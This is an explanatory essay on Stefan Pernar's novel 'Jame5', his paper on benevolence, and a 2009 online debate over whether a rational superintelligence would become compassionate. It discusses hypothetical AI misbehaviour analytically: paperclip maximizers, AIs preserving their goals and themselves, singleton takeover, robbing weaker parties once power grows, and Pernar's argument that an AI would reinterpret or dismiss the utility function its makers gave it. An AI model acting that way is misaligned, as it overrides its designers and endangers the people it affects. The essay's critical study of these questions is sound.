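# Stefan Pernar's "Jame5" and its case for a benevolent superintelligence

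## What "Jame5" is and what is known of it

"Jame5" is a novel that Stefan Pernar wrote between roughly 2005 and 2007 to present his ethics for artificial intelligence. It is about how to make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, good for the people who have to live with it. Pernar also made his case in a short companion paper, *Benevolence*, where he derives a definition of goodness from natural selection and then works out what goal a self-improving AI should have. The novel's tenth chapter repeats part of that argument and some of its wording, including a remark about opposable thumbs.

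On the first page of the paper, Pernar gives his job as Director Corporate Security Office at Siemens Ltd. in China, with an address in Beijing. He did not build AI systems for a living, but he took his vocabulary from a small group of people who had been arguing about superintelligence for some years. The book makes little sense to readers who don't know that vocabulary.

### Friendly AI and the SL4 list

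Much of that arguing took place on SL4, a mailing list that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in the early 2000s. The name is short for "shock level 4", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can discuss calmly. Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose effects on humanity are reliably good. An AI could be polite, helpful and pleasant to talk to without being Friendly in this sense.

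The usual argument on the list for why goodness has to be designed in began with a utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. For each action open to it, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. More intelligence improves the agent's probability estimates and lets it find more actions to consider, but doesn't change the ranking. If the ranking gives one point per paperclip and nothing for anything else, a more intelligent agent makes more paperclips and has no reason to spare people who are in the way.

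Such an agent would have to judge any proposed change to its values by the values it already has, and by those values a future self that cares less about paperclips is a bad outcome. So the people who took this view did not expect the agent to correct its own mistake, and thought that the designers had to get the values right before the system became powerful. Pernar would later dispute this step in the argument.

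An AI's supergoal is its highest goal, which all its other goals, or subgoals, serve. An AI with the supergoal of curing a disease may acquire the subgoal of buying laboratory equipment, and it should drop that subgoal as soon as the equipment stops helping. Any error in the supergoal affects all the subgoals. In an example from Pernar's paper, an AI told to "do good" might interpret this as "increase fitness" and start converting the available matter into computing hardware.

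In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to avoid such errors without having to write down a complete list of human values. Designers would instead specify a procedure for the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and to act on those wishes where they agreed. The idea is attractive, but even then people's wishes might not agree on very much.

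Pernar took over the term but used it more loosely. In his abstract, he wants to honour the extrapolated volition of humankind. Later he writes of an individual's extrapolated volition, and uses it to forbid the AI from giving someone a false impression of having grown as a person. This is a different idea from Yudkowsky's. Although one person's improved wishes can rule out deceiving that person, they cannot settle what an AI should do when two people want incompatible things.

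Pernar opens the paper by observing that everyone would like their own condition to improve, but that in one shared world these wishes can't all be satisfied at once. Philosophers have debated for millennia how people should live and divide resources, and differences of opinion have led to many wars. He feared that people would use self-improving AIs as tools in the same conflicts and make them worse, and he meant a well-defined supergoal of benevolence to prevent this. His worry applies even to an AI that does exactly what its owner asks, unlike the AI in the paperclip example, which escapes its makers' intentions.

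### How much to leave to the machine

People who agreed that someone had to design an AI's values still disagreed over how much to specify. A December 2007 blog post unrelated to Pernar, *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* (Peter, 2007), illustrates the dispute. It discusses criticisms from SL4 of Tim Freeman's design for an AI that would serve human utility functions. The critics complained that Freeman kept adjusting the design until it matched present-day intuitions in particular cases.

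One of these cases was whether the AI would pay the grocer. Peter thought the concern misplaced. If property rights really are good for people, an AI that infers what people want from their behaviour and models what property rights do for them should decide by itself to pay the grocer. If it decides otherwise, and other checks on its performance show no flaw, it may have found something better than property rights.

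Much depends on this proviso, as Peter saw. He wrote that if there are no decent ways to check an AI's effects on something like happiness, then we probably do not understand well enough what we mean by maximizing utility. He also found no clear explanation in Freeman's paper of how the AI would derive a utility function from observed behaviour, though he acknowledged that the source code, which he had not read, might contain one.

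His other example was Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of Heaven or Hell should outweigh all ordinary considerations. Freeman had worried that an AI would be hard to predict if it considered Heaven and Hell when deciding whether to buy apples. Peter was less bothered. Humans have a poor record with very small probabilities, so he thought that where the AI and human intuition disagreed about the wager, the humans were more likely to be wrong.

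Peter was thus willing to trust an AI's reasoning a long way about how to achieve its goals, but the goals were still human ones that somebody had built it to serve. In Pernar's paper from about the same period, the designers also choose the supergoal, and the paper ends with a proposed wording for one. By 2009 Pernar went much further, claiming that a sufficiently rational AI would correct an uncompassionate supergoal by itself.

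### When Pernar wrote it

The best evidence for the book's dates is a comment Pernar made during an online argument in November 2009. When asked which premises he needed for the claim that compassion is a condition for existence, he replied that he had spent two years writing "Jame5" before he reached the "initial insight" from which the rest eventually followed. He said he had spent the previous two years refining and expanding the theory, and expected to need another year or two to link it into a single consistent text.

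Counting back from November 2009, the refining began around the end of 2007 and the writing around the end of 2005. These dates fit another remark Pernar made in the same discussion. He had predicted that compassion would turn out to be central to the major spiritual traditions, and he said that he started looking for this in late 2007 and found the connection a year later in Karen Armstrong's book *The Great Transformation*. Both remarks are recollections in round numbers, so the dates could easily be off by several months. They are also dates for the work on *Jame5*, not its publication. Pernar named no publisher or edition in that exchange.

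The order of events matters more than the exact months. By Pernar's own account the insight came after two years of writing, and the doctrine that compassion is universal among rational minds came later still, so it would be a mistake to read his 2009 position back into the novel. The companion paper supports this. It never uses the word "compassion", and its content looks like an earlier stage of his thinking. Its latest citation is from 2006, which shows only that he finished it in that year or later. The paper overlaps with the novel's tenth chapter, which links the novel to that earlier stage too.

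By 2009 there was a website named after the book, which Pernar also used to publish his arguments. He told the questioner to start with a post on another of his sites, about rational morality, and follow the links to a post on the "Jame5" site that gave the detailed argument. Readers had to piece together his reasons from blog posts, and he said the project was by no means done. Neither his comments in that discussion nor the paper recounts the novel's plot, so they are evidence of the ideas behind the book but not of how he turned them into a story.

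## The argument of Pernar's paper on benevolence

In the companion paper, *Benevolence – a Materialist Philosophy of Goodness*, Pernar argues from natural selection to a goal for a machine in a few pages. The undated paper circulated as an attachment to a message on the AGI mailing list, which is for people interested in building artificial general intelligence. In the paper's abstract, he promises a universal definition of goodness, but his section headings contain three: good is what is left, good is what is human, and good is what increases human fitness. These are different claims, and most of the difficulties arise where he moves from one to the next.

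### Good is what is left

Pernar begins by asking why eating is pleasant, which he thinks needs explaining because there is no goodness in the food itself. He argues that ancestors who did not enjoy overeating when they had the chance died in the winter after a bad harvest, so people today descend from those who did enjoy it. Selection removes the alternatives without aiming at the good, and whatever remains must have been fitter than what went extinct. Fitness here means something like the capacity to persist under natural selection. Pernar never defines it, which is awkward because he later defines three other terms with it.

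Pernar wants the same principle to cover morality and economics, so he needs a way to extend it from bodies to ideas. He takes one from Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist whose 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science* describes evolution as a series of metasystem transitions. In such a transition, independent parts come together under a new system that controls how they interact, and the whole then acts as an individual with its own goals. Single cells became multicellular organisms in this way. Turchin also described the evolution of cognition as a series of levels, each controlling the one below, and Pernar changed the upper levels.

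| Level | Turchin's list, as Pernar gives it | Pernar's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Movement (control of position) | Movement |
| 1 | Simple reflex | Simple reflex |
| 2 | Complex reflex | Complex reflex |
| 3 | Association | Association |
| 4 | Human thinking | Imagination |
| 5 | Culture | Human thinking |
| 6 | | Beliefs |
| 7 | | Charisma and science |

Pernar accepted level 3, association, which lets an individual form new reflexes during its own life. Before it, an animal's wiring could change only by mutation, from one generation to the next. But he found the next step, from association straight to human thought, implausibly large. He added imagination between them because it lets an individual learn a skill before needing it, and he cited Turchin's own discussion of play to show the benefit of this. In Pernar's version, thought is the control of imagination.

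Pernar also thought "culture" was too narrow a name for what controls thought. He replaced it with "beliefs", which include personal world views, scientific insights, biases and even memory errors. In his account, charisma and, to a lesser degree, science control beliefs. This part is sketchy, because science appears both as a kind of belief and as something that controls beliefs, and Pernar gives no reason for adding the new level. Little of his argument depends on that level, though, since the next step requires only that beliefs vary and that selection acts on the people who hold them.

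People would hold different beliefs if they had been born in another century or culture, and Pernar concludes from this that humans are born able to hold an essentially random set of beliefs. Selection then eliminates the unfit beliefs. Everything people call good or bad is among the beliefs that have survived so far.

"Random" is too strong, even by Pernar's own account, because if science controls beliefs at all, evidence has some effect on what people believe. But his argument only needs the weaker claim that beliefs differ a lot and some of them help their holders survive.

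Pernar admits that, apart from a small set of beliefs, the principle does not help anyone identify which beliefs are fit, because any belief that still exists may outlive the others. Any judgment made in advance is speculation. Humans, for example, cannot assume that they are fitter than cockroaches, because a nuclear war could show that thumbs and a large brain were less useful for survival than a high tolerance for radiation.

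### What an AI might make of "do good"

Pernar next considers a self-improving AI, which he thinks would realize that anything that does not pursue fitness will eventually lose out to something that does. It would therefore devote much of its effort to becoming fitter. This makes the supergoal "do good" dangerous. The AI would find that "good" refers to whatever survives selection, so it would try to increase its own fitness by turning all available matter and energy into computronium, which is matter arranged for computing. Pernar does not say why it would never stop. Presumably more computing power always helps a little against threats it has not met yet.

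Naming a beneficiary does not solve this problem. An AI instructed to do good toward humanity might decide to increase humanity's fitness and convert the solar system into computronium to defend against hostile AIs built by aliens. This might make humanity as a whole safer, but the instruction does not protect any particular person or the planet they live on.

Pernar's remedy is to word the supergoal as "good is what is human" or, at greater length, "treat individual humans as if they were maximally fit". The AI should then act as though people had no room for improvement and no longer try to make them fitter, which Pernar calls counterintuitive.

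### Bliss and its cost

To explain the remedy, Pernar divides the history of the universe into four phases. The first runs from the big bang to the first self-copying chemicals. Then came replicators that adapted passively to their surroundings, then creatures that could move and react, and finally humans, who use tools to change their surroundings to suit themselves.

In Pernar's account, suffering first appears in creatures that move. Their genes come to encode an increasingly detailed model of their optimal state, such as being well fed, protected and able to reproduce. Once creatures can learn, memes (ideas and habits that pass from one individual to another) also encode part of the model. An individual feels joy when it is near this state and suffers when it is not. Pernar describes suffering as an alarm set off by conditions that made some ancestor less likely to pass on its genes.

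The model is only a best guess. A child's existence is evidence that its parents were fit, but nobody knows yet whether the child is, and the world may have changed since its genes proved useful. For example, for someone with an urge to overeat in a city full of cheap food, the state that feels optimal no longer is.

Under the heading "Ignorance is Bliss", Pernar describes how the AI could remove the mismatch by changing the world and leaving the person alone. It would read all of someone's genes and memes and build an environment in which every one of them was as fit as possible. The person would face no selection pressure and would stay at the centre of their own optimal state, unaware of any shortcoming.

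But people with no selection pressure on them can't grow towards higher fitness, and if they know this, they suffer from knowing it. Pernar considers this the one kind of suffering that the plan cannot remove. The AI could remove it by making people believe that they were growing, but he rules out such deception on the grounds of extrapolated volition, so suffering cannot be ended completely.

Because the AI has made a world to fit the person, the person cannot become any fitter in that world. Growth must then mean fitness for some other environment, perhaps the one outside the shelter, but Pernar does not say which. In *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel equated growth with an increase in the complexity of patterns. Pernar objects that this does not settle which growth is desirable, and he proposes fitness as the target. But since he does not specify an environment,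 his target is not much more definite than Goertzel's.

### Two ways to grow, and a merger

Pernar offers two alternatives to permanent bliss. In one, the AI allows a person as much suffering as the lack of growth would have caused, but uses it to help the person grow. In the other, the AI may allow any amount of suffering in exchange for much more growth, as long as it offsets the suffering with an equal or greater reward.

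Either way, the AI would gradually bring back the selection pressures until natural selection acted on the person at full force. By then the AI would have put far more effort into its own fitness than the person had, and would be the fittest entity the person could know of. Pernar reasons that since the person also wants to be fitter, they will want to merge into the AI.

This looks like a metasystem transition, with people in the position of the cells. It is less clear why a person who cares about fitness should want it. If fitness is the capacity to persist, joining a fitter entity helps a person only if they still exist afterwards, and Pernar speaks of "personal extinguishment". He compares this to Nirvana, which he takes to mean ceasing to exist, a reading many Buddhists would reject. He concedes that the prospect is not appealing from a human point of view. He would therefore make growth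 optional, following Goertzel's idea of voluntary, joyous growth.

### The supergoal and a worked example

The supergoal that Pernar proposes at the end has three clauses:

1. The AI should keep involuntary human suffering to a minimum.
2. Any suffering that it cannot avoid should go towards growth.
3. When people suffer voluntarily and this contributes to their growth, the AI should give them at least as much joy in return.

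Pernar defines suffering as a negative experience that corresponds to feeling oneself move away from the model of optimal fitness in one's genes and memes. Joy is a positive experience that corresponds to moving closer to that model. Growth is an absolute increase in the individual's fitness. Suffering and joy therefore depend on what a person's inherited model favours, while growth depends on the person's actual fitness, so an overeater can feel joy while becoming less fit.

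An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see how the clauses work together. It assumes that being barred from growth causes a person 10 units of suffering, and ignores the everyday pleasures that all three arrangements might offer.

| Arrangement | Suffering | Joy in return | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent bliss | 10 | 0 | None |
| Suffering kept to the minimum | 10 | 0 | Some |
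| Suffering offset by reward | 100 | At least 100 | Much more |

Pernar prefers the minimal path to permanent bliss because both carry the same loss, but only the minimal path gives the person anything in return. Subtracting suffering from joy gives −10 for both, and 0 or better for the path with 100 units of suffering. A simple total would therefore favour the harshest arrangement, even with 1,000 or a million units of suffering, as long as the reward increased to match.

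The distinction between voluntary and involuntary suffering prevents this. If the person has not agreed to the 100 units, they count as involuntary, and the AI must avoid the 90 that are avoidable. Under the second clause, it must put the remaining 10 towards growth. If the person has agreed to the 100 units, the third clause applies and the AI must provide at least 100 units of joy. Even a promise of 1,000 units of joy would not entitle the AI to impose the 100 units of suffering on someone who had refused.

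That is a strength of the wording, but much depends on the word "voluntary", which Pernar does not define. He put charisma above beliefs on his ladder, and an AI far more capable than any human would presumably be very persuasive. It could talk someone into the 100 units without giving them a false impression about their growth, which is the only interference with a person's self that he explicitly forbids.

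The figure of 10 units is also doubtful, because Pernar assumes without argument that growing involves exactly the same loss as not growing. If a little growth, at a loss of 3 units, were enough to stop a person feeling frustrated, the first clause would require the AI to stop at 3. People who do not care about growing would lose nothing in permanent bliss, so it would be better for them than either alternative.

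Pernar's final definition of joy has a further problem. If joy comes from moving closer to the optimal state, people who are always at its centre feel none, so they don't suffer but aren't in bliss either. His earlier account avoids this because being close to the optimal state is enough for joy. The final definition also makes the third clause easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI moves a volunteer 100 units away from their optimal state and then brings them back. If each unit of distance counts the same in both directions, the return trip alone produces 100 units of joy, and the AI has made up for the suffering it caused just by ending it.

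### Does survival show that something is good?

Pernar's account of food is a reasonable explanation of why people enjoy eating, but it doesn't follow that eating is good, or that anyone ought to promote whatever selection leaves behind. In a 2006 SL4 message titled *Re: What would an AGI be interested in?*, a poster drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Replying to someone who doubted that a superintelligent being would have a useless goal, the poster wrote that humans like sex and status because selection favoured those goals, and that no goal is inherently meaningful, since minds of a particular structure just happen to like certain goals. The message was not about Pernar, but it shows that one can accept the whole evolutionary account without getting a definition of goodness from it.

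He could answer that "good" is simply his name for what survives. The principle would then be true by definition, but it would give nobody a reason to care about the good. A world of efficient, joyless machines would also be good if it outlasted the alternatives. People on SL4 had already taken that sort of possibility seriously. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, welcomed an essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some "upward" evolutionary trajectories could lead to dystopian outcomes. If Bostrom was right, what survives may not be good.

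Even if only selection reveals fitness, an AI could use fitness as a guide by estimating which traits were likely to last, much as forecasters predict the weather. But it would need to know in which environment and for how long, and Pernar specifies neither. And if every judgment of fitness made in advance is speculation, so is the judgment that the AI is the fittest entity around, on which Pernar rests the case for merging with it.

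Pernar's claim that an AI must pursue fitness or be replaced has a gap as well. Selection can favour agents that are fit without favouring agents whose goal is to be fit. The ancestors in his example pursued food, not fitness, and the ones with the right appetites left descendants. Selection also requires competitors, and a single AI powerful enough to prevent rivals from appearing would have none, except perhaps aliens.

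### Where the protection of humans comes from

If good is what is left, and computronium helps the AI to be what is left, then the AI is following the first definition of goodness when it turns the available matter into computronium. Pernar treats this as a disaster, as nearly everyone else would, but he can't get that verdict from fitness. He introduces "good is what is human" expressly to prevent the outcome. By using the words "as if" in the longer version, he again admits that fitness alone doesn't protect humans, since nobody would need to treat them as if they were maximally fit if they already were.

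The protection is therefore a value that Pernar added to the evolutionary argument. It may still be a good one, but that argument gives the supergoal little support, so the supergoal has to be justified on its own merits. Its limits also look arbitrary given the argument. Pernar says suffering began with animals, long before human thought, yet the first clause covers only human suffering.

The addition also conflicts with what Pernar says about AIs. Looking after billions of people takes matter and energy, and the supergoal doesn't limit how much of either the AI may keep for itself. If an AI that neglects its own fitness loses out to one that doesn't, a guardian AI is at a disadvantage against a rival with no such duties. Pernar could reply that the guardian would be so far ahead that it could spare the resources. That is possible, but then the selection pressure on it is weak, and Pernar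 no longer has a reason to expect every AI to pursue fitness.

This is why the wording of the supergoal mattered so much to Pernar at this stage. He expected an AI to discover the importance of fitness by itself, and he saw that discovery as the danger. He relied on the designers to write the protection of humans into the supergoal. He does not suggest in the paper that an AI would come to value protecting humans unaided, though in 2009 he would argue that it would arrive at compassion unaided.

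## The claim that a rational AI would become compassionate, and how readers answered

There are no known replies to "Jame5" or its companion paper on SL4 or the AGI list from 2007 and 2008, so it is unclear how Pernar's intended readers first received his ideas. They were interested in the subject, though. Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, answered questions on SL4 about the design that Peter discussed a month later. The initials stand for "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence".

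The computer engineer Wei Dai asked how an AI could weigh one person's wishes against another's. If you multiply everything in an agent's utility function by ten, the agent still makes the same choices, so its behaviour doesn't show how strongly it wants something compared with somebody else. Freeman answered that the AI could put everyone on the same limited scale, say from 0 to 1,023, and maximize a weighted average. Suppose two people have equal weight. If one outcome is worth 1,000 to the first person and 200 to the second, and another is worth 300 and 700, the averages are 600 and 500, and the AI picks the first outcome. The common scale is debatable, but this AI is clearly compassionate because Freeman designed it to be, whereas Pernar argued two years later that a rational AI would become compassionate without anyone building compassion into it.

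### The argument of 2009

Pernar made this argument in November 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The short version, which a reader copied into the discussion from one of his blog posts, starts from the premises that compassion is a universal value and that AIs have a basic drive to avoid counterfeit utility. Pernar concluded that, if both are true, a "transhuman AI" (a superintelligence) would dismiss any utility function that conflicts with compassion.

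Pernar used "universal" to mean that any sufficiently rational mind would recognize compassion as a moral value. He still held that the good is whatever increases fitness, but he now counted compassion, like eating and avoiding trains, among the conditions of lasting existence. He thought that anyone who lacked it would be less likely to survive, especially in the very long run.

The second premise comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who tried to work out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) what almost any goal-directed AI would do unless its designers prevented it. One of his examples is a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible. The machine could raise its count of wins by changing the number in its memory, but it would not have won any more games. The higher count would be counterfeit utility, a measured success that does not achieve the goal. Omohundro expected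 a capable AI to see this and guard against such shortcuts.

Pernar argued that an AI that knew compassion to be universal would question the sanity of anyone who gave it an uncompassionate utility function. It would suspect that the function was counterfeit and reinterpret it.

Pernar gave a second argument for the same conclusion, "in brevity bordering on libel". It starts from the assumption that existing is preferable to not existing. Pernar turned this preference into a rule about how anyone ought to act by applying Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Such a principle has to allow for other people's existence too, so the goal of continuing to exist becomes "ensure continued co-existence", and the AI has as much concern for others as for itself.

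In his earlier paper, Pernar also expected an AI to reinterpret its supergoal in the light of evolution, but he saw this as the danger that careful wording had to prevent. By 2009 he saw it as the safeguard. He still expected the AI to work out what evolution rewards and change its goal to match, but he had come to think that evolution rewards compassion.

When a questioner summed up his position as "unFriendly AI is not a problem", Pernar answered "Not exactly", because compassion would emerge as a subgoal. He then said that unFriendly AI would not be a problem, since the AI would reinterpret any uncompassionate utility function. These two accounts do not fit together well. An AI with compassion only as a subgoal would drop it once it no longer served the supergoal. If the AI changes the supergoal itself, its compassion is more secure, but Pernar then has to explain why it would make the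 change.

### Whether compassion always pays

Readers first challenged the claim that compassion is universal. The commenter AdeleneDawner pointed out that it isn't universal even among humans. Pernar replied that his claim was about what rational minds recognize, and that people without compassion are less rational. He cited antisocial personality disorder, saying that the word "disorder" marks the condition as unfit, and added that the existence of blind people does not refute the advantages of sight.

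The first half of this reply is fair, since people can fail to recognize something true, but the reply also protects the claim from any possible counterexample. Another commenter showed this by rewriting Pernar's sentences to be about a religion, so that any sufficiently rational mind will accept the faith and those who don't are suffering from Unbeliever Disorder. The same commenter doubted that a Stone Age psychiatrist would have seen a disorder in a trait that was useful for fighting other tribes and gaining status. Unlike blindness, which is a handicap almost everywhere, ruthlessness is sometimes an advantage. Thrasymachus raises this problem in Plato's *Republic* when he asks how the just man can do better than an unjust man who acts justly whenever that is to his advantage.

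As evidence that a rational AI would become compassionate, Pernar noted that compassion was central to the teachings of Zoroaster, the Buddha, Laozi and Jesus, who lived far apart and in different cultures. The commenter CronDAS answered that compassion had evolved only once, in mammals, and asked for an example of an intelligent non-mammal that had it. Pernar objected that this was too much to ask, because humans are the only known example of human-level rationality.

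Pernar was right that nobody could meet the demand, but if there is only one example, there is very little evidence about rational minds in general, and his blog post had said that we have "every reason to believe" the claim. A commenter called Robin also objected that similar ideas among humans show only what humans are like, and suggested better evidence. Dogs, wolves and perhaps some birds show behaviour that resembles morality, and some of it probably evolved independently. Pernar at first called the suggestion so far off the mark that it "borders on the random", although it helped his case more than the religions did. It supports a modest version of his first premise, that evolution tends to produce some kind of morality in social animals. Robin accepted that version but doubted that AIs would face the same pressures.

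Pernar also quoted Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* that high moral standards give an individual little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but that a tribe whose members are loyal, brave, sympathetic and ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat other tribes. This is a reasonable argument for how sympathy might spread. But the sympathy Darwin describes is between members of a tribe and helps them defeat other tribes, so the passage gives no reason to expect kindness towards outsiders, and humans could easily be outsiders to a group of cooperating AIs.

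### One dominant AI, or many

CronDAS also asked why anyone should care what evolution favours if people could form a singleton, a single power with no rivals, and end evolution. Self-replicating nanobots that destroyed all life on Earth would be fitter than what they replaced, CronDAS argued, and CronDAS could not see what that had to do with goodness.

Pernar called this "the typical Bostromian reply", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and promised a detailed critique of Bostrom later. He answered that CronDAS already cared about evolution. People enjoy food and feel pain, he argued, because their ancestors would otherwise have died, and nobody could ignore such conditions for long.

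A commenter called wedrifid replied that in probably about 40 years, depending on when someone built a general AI, nothing wedrifid did to conform to evolution would make a difference, because no human could compete with a superintelligence. In wedrifid's view, the only plausible chance of survival was for someone to build a system that dominated all competition and let humans live because its makers had programmed it to. Wedrifid thus saw evolution as a threat to people, and a well-designed AI as their protection against it.

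Pernar insisted that evolution is a force of nature and that nobody can ignore it forever. Someone replied that gravity is one too, and that it was time to reach escape velocity. Pernar then compared resisting evolution to hovering a space shuttle at an altitude of 10 km, where it will eventually run out of fuel and crash, however much it carries.

The shuttle needs fuel because gravity never stops pulling on it, but selection stops when there are no competitors. A singleton might not be able to prevent competition forever, since its own copies could diverge and start to compete. But even if an uncompassionate AI is bound to fail eventually, that could take millions of years, and the AI could kill everybody in the first week. This is the biggest weakness in Pernar's appeal to the long run, which shows at most that ruthless AIs will not last forever.

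Kaj Sotala, who had answered Pernar on a personal blog, made the most useful distinction, between soft and hard takeoffs. Sotala thought Pernar's argument was valid in a soft takeoff, where a large pool of AIs interact over an extended period. But in a hard takeoff, Sotala argued, one or a few AIs gain control too quickly for the pressure towards compassion to work, and "we simply get a paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. One commenter mistook this passage for a concession by Pernar and thought it cleared up the confusion. Pernar corrected the attribution, which left him defending the claim without the restriction to soft takeoffs that makes it plausible.

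Even a soft takeoff may be less reassuring than Sotala's summary suggests. Another commenter pointed out that AIs living among other AIs could well develop altruism towards each other, but would not extend it to humans unless humans could get in their way. Someone else argued that an AI with a single goal has no reason to tolerate rivals, whether takeoff is fast or slow, unless AI capability has a low ceiling and some projects are too big for one AI.

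Whether a rational AI behaves well can depend on how powerful it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI gains 60 units by trading with a neighbour. If it robs the neighbour instead, it gains 100 when the robbery succeeds and nothing when it fails. With a 50% chance of success, robbery is worth 50 on average, so trade is better. If the AI becomes strong enough to succeed 95% of the time, robbery is worth 95 on average, and the AI loses its reason to behave well, even though it is just as rational as before and has the same goal.

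### Why an AI would change its goal

Robin raised two objections that apply even if Pernar is right that every rational mind would recognize compassion as a universal value. The first was that no argument is so compelling that all possible minds will accept it. Pernar agreed, but said that the AIs people build on purpose are a small part of all possible minds. These AIs have a utility function and improve themselves, and they have to be rational to improve themselves. This seems right as far as it goes, because a mind that ignored good arguments would be bad at redesigning itself.

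Robin's second objection was Hume's, that no set of facts about how the world is implies, by itself, how anyone ought to act. An AI could accept the whole proof and carry on as before, because its utility function doesn't refer to the proof. Pernar answered that "two very basic acts of will", the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, are enough to overcome this objection.

*Evolutionary Values*, an essay on Principia Cybernetica, the website from which Pernar had quoted Turchin's views on ethics, is more careful on this point. It says that primary values must be consistent with evolution but cannot be derived from nature, and then takes survival as the primary value. Pernar does something similar when he starts from a desire to exist. That is a legitimate way to build an ethics, but it only gives reasons to someone who already shares the starting point, so his argument depends on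 whether the AI wants to exist.

The questioner who had asked Pernar for his premises thought that a rational AI might not choose to go on existing. A paperclip maximizer would rather have its own parts made into paperclips if this led to more paperclips. Pernar replied that any being with a goal needs to exist at least long enough to achieve it. This is true of nearly all goals, and Omohundro had argued the same, but it makes survival only a means to the goal. The AI would protect itself while that helped it make paperclips, then convert its own body when nothing else was left to convert.

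Wanting to be rational doesn't guarantee compassion either. One commenter explained that most people on the site used "rationality" to mean general methods for forming accurate beliefs and achieving goals. A paperclip maximizer can want to be rational in this sense and become better at making paperclips. Pernar seems to have had a richer idea of reason, in which some goals are themselves irrational. He would need to defend that idea separately, because neither self-improvement nor Omohundro's drives require it.

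The questioner also saw no reason why a paperclip maximizer would want its maxims to be universal, and thought it would just overpower anyone who disagreed. Pernar answered that any being that aims to do something objectively good must want its maxims to be universal. Another commenter asked why a paperclip maximizer would have that aim. Pernar had set out to show that the AI would come to care about morality, but here he assumed that it already did.

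Kant's test might not rule out paperclips anyway. *Evolutionary Values* gives the example that if everyone committed murder, there would soon be no victims left, so universal murder defeats itself. Universal paperclip-making would produce many paperclips, so it does not defeat itself in this way. Pernar also had a related test, which counts a utility function as irrational if pursuing it eventually leaves the agent unable to produce any more utility. He thought that "ensure continued co-existence" was the only utility function that passed. A paperclip maximizer that has used up all the matter it can reach fails this test, but it has no reason to care, because it has done as well as it could by its own standard.

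The remaining step, counterfeit utility, was supposed to make the AI change its goal. In Omohundro's account, an AI decides whether a success is counterfeit by checking it against the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer would accept real paperclips as success. It would reject as counterfeit both a false count of paperclips and a new goal of co-existence that got in the way of making them. In the same paper, Omohundro reached the usual conclusion of the SL4 list, that most AIs will try to preserve their utility functions. Pernar therefore took one of his two premises from a paper in which Omohundro argued against the conclusion Pernar drew.

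Sotala made the point without any theory by comparing AI with humans, and Robin repeated the comparison with approval. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, and learning this hasn't bothered them. They use contraception, and few feel any duty to bring their values into line with what evolution shaped them to do. Pernar replied by asking whether it would be self-contradictory not to act compassionately if compassion were a condition of our existence. It would be for someone who wants above all to go on existing, but for anyone else it would be a risk, or a loss they are willing to accept.

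Pernar's step does work for one kind of AI, the kind whose goal is to do what its makers really want. If they give it a cruel instruction, it should ask whether they were thinking clearly, and it may do well to reinterpret what they said. But that AI already cares about its makers' considered wishes because somebody built it to, so Pernar's argument again depends on the designers, as in his earlier paper.

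### What Pernar could still ask his critics

Pernar was better at challenging his critics' position than at defending his own. He asked why, if values are relative, anyone should want a superintelligence to have one particular set of them. One reader cheerfully accepted that their own values were arbitrary, said they came from biology and evolution, and needed no further reason for them. This reader said they would, if it were possible, build a machine that was very good at doing things they liked, and that other people would be fine because they happened to be quite altruistic.

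That answer is consistent, but a less altruistic person would give it too, and Pernar had worried from the start about people using AIs as tools in their conflicts. He reasonably wanted something better than the whims of whoever builds the AI first. But his question is about which goals people should choose, and the answer doesn't affect what an AI will do with the goal it gets.

Pernar proposed "ensure continued co-existence" as a value that nobody could object to. A commenter replied that no values are unobjectionable, because an agent that wants every atom in the universe for its own ends would object to anyone else existing. The commenter also found the phrase vague and invited Pernar to apply it to some trolley problems, the thought experiments in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Elsewhere Pernar had written that a rational agent respects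 everyone's utility function by striking "the most rational compromise". Unlike Freeman, he offered neither a scale nor a rule for averaging, so it is hard to say what his AI would do when two people cannot both have what they want, or cannot both live.

The most sympathetic reader was Tim Tyler, who started a separate discussion to continue the argument. Tyler agreed that morality has an objective basis, in the sense that nature favours some moral systems over others. To test this, he proposed a thought experiment in which the history of the universe is rerun many times, and the values of living things are compared once they have spread through most of it. Moral objectivists would be right if the values came out much the same each time, and relativists would be right if they came out very different. He expected to find a lot of truth in the objectivist position.

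But the values Tyler expected nature to favour were not especially kind. He based them on a principle about maximizing entropy, and he allowed that several moral systems might do equally well. He also thought people might be able to build "handicapped superintelligences", which depart from what nature favours but could survive, at least for a while. Yudkowsky, who took part in the discussion, objected that a value on which the universe converges has nothing to do with "the function I try to compute" when deciding what to do. Another comment asked Tyler to imagine that nearly all species except humans prefer to spend eternity in blissful stupor under the care of machines. This would be a fact about aliens, and it is hard to see why it should change anybody's mind about how to live. Tyler replied that he used "morality" to mean the values that creatures actually hold. In that sense, his prediction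 could be true even if compassion were not among the values nature favours.

### Later arguments

A year after the debate, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman made the sceptics' case more fully in *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010). People often cooperate because they need each other and can punish each other. Fox and Shulman argued that these reasons weaken when one party is far more powerful than the rest. A superintelligence might then gain more by taking what humans have than by trading with them.

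Lincoln Cannon, a writer on religion and transhumanism, has defended a conclusion closer to Pernar's in his New God Argument. He reasons that as a civilization's destructive power grows and spreads to more of its members, the civilization will probably destroy itself unless it also becomes more compassionate. Any superhuman civilization that survives is therefore likely to be more compassionate than ours. Like Sotala's version of Pernar's argument, this depends on there being many powerful agents who can destroy one another. It also concerns which civilizations last, so it is little help in predicting how the first superintelligence on Earth would treat the people already here.

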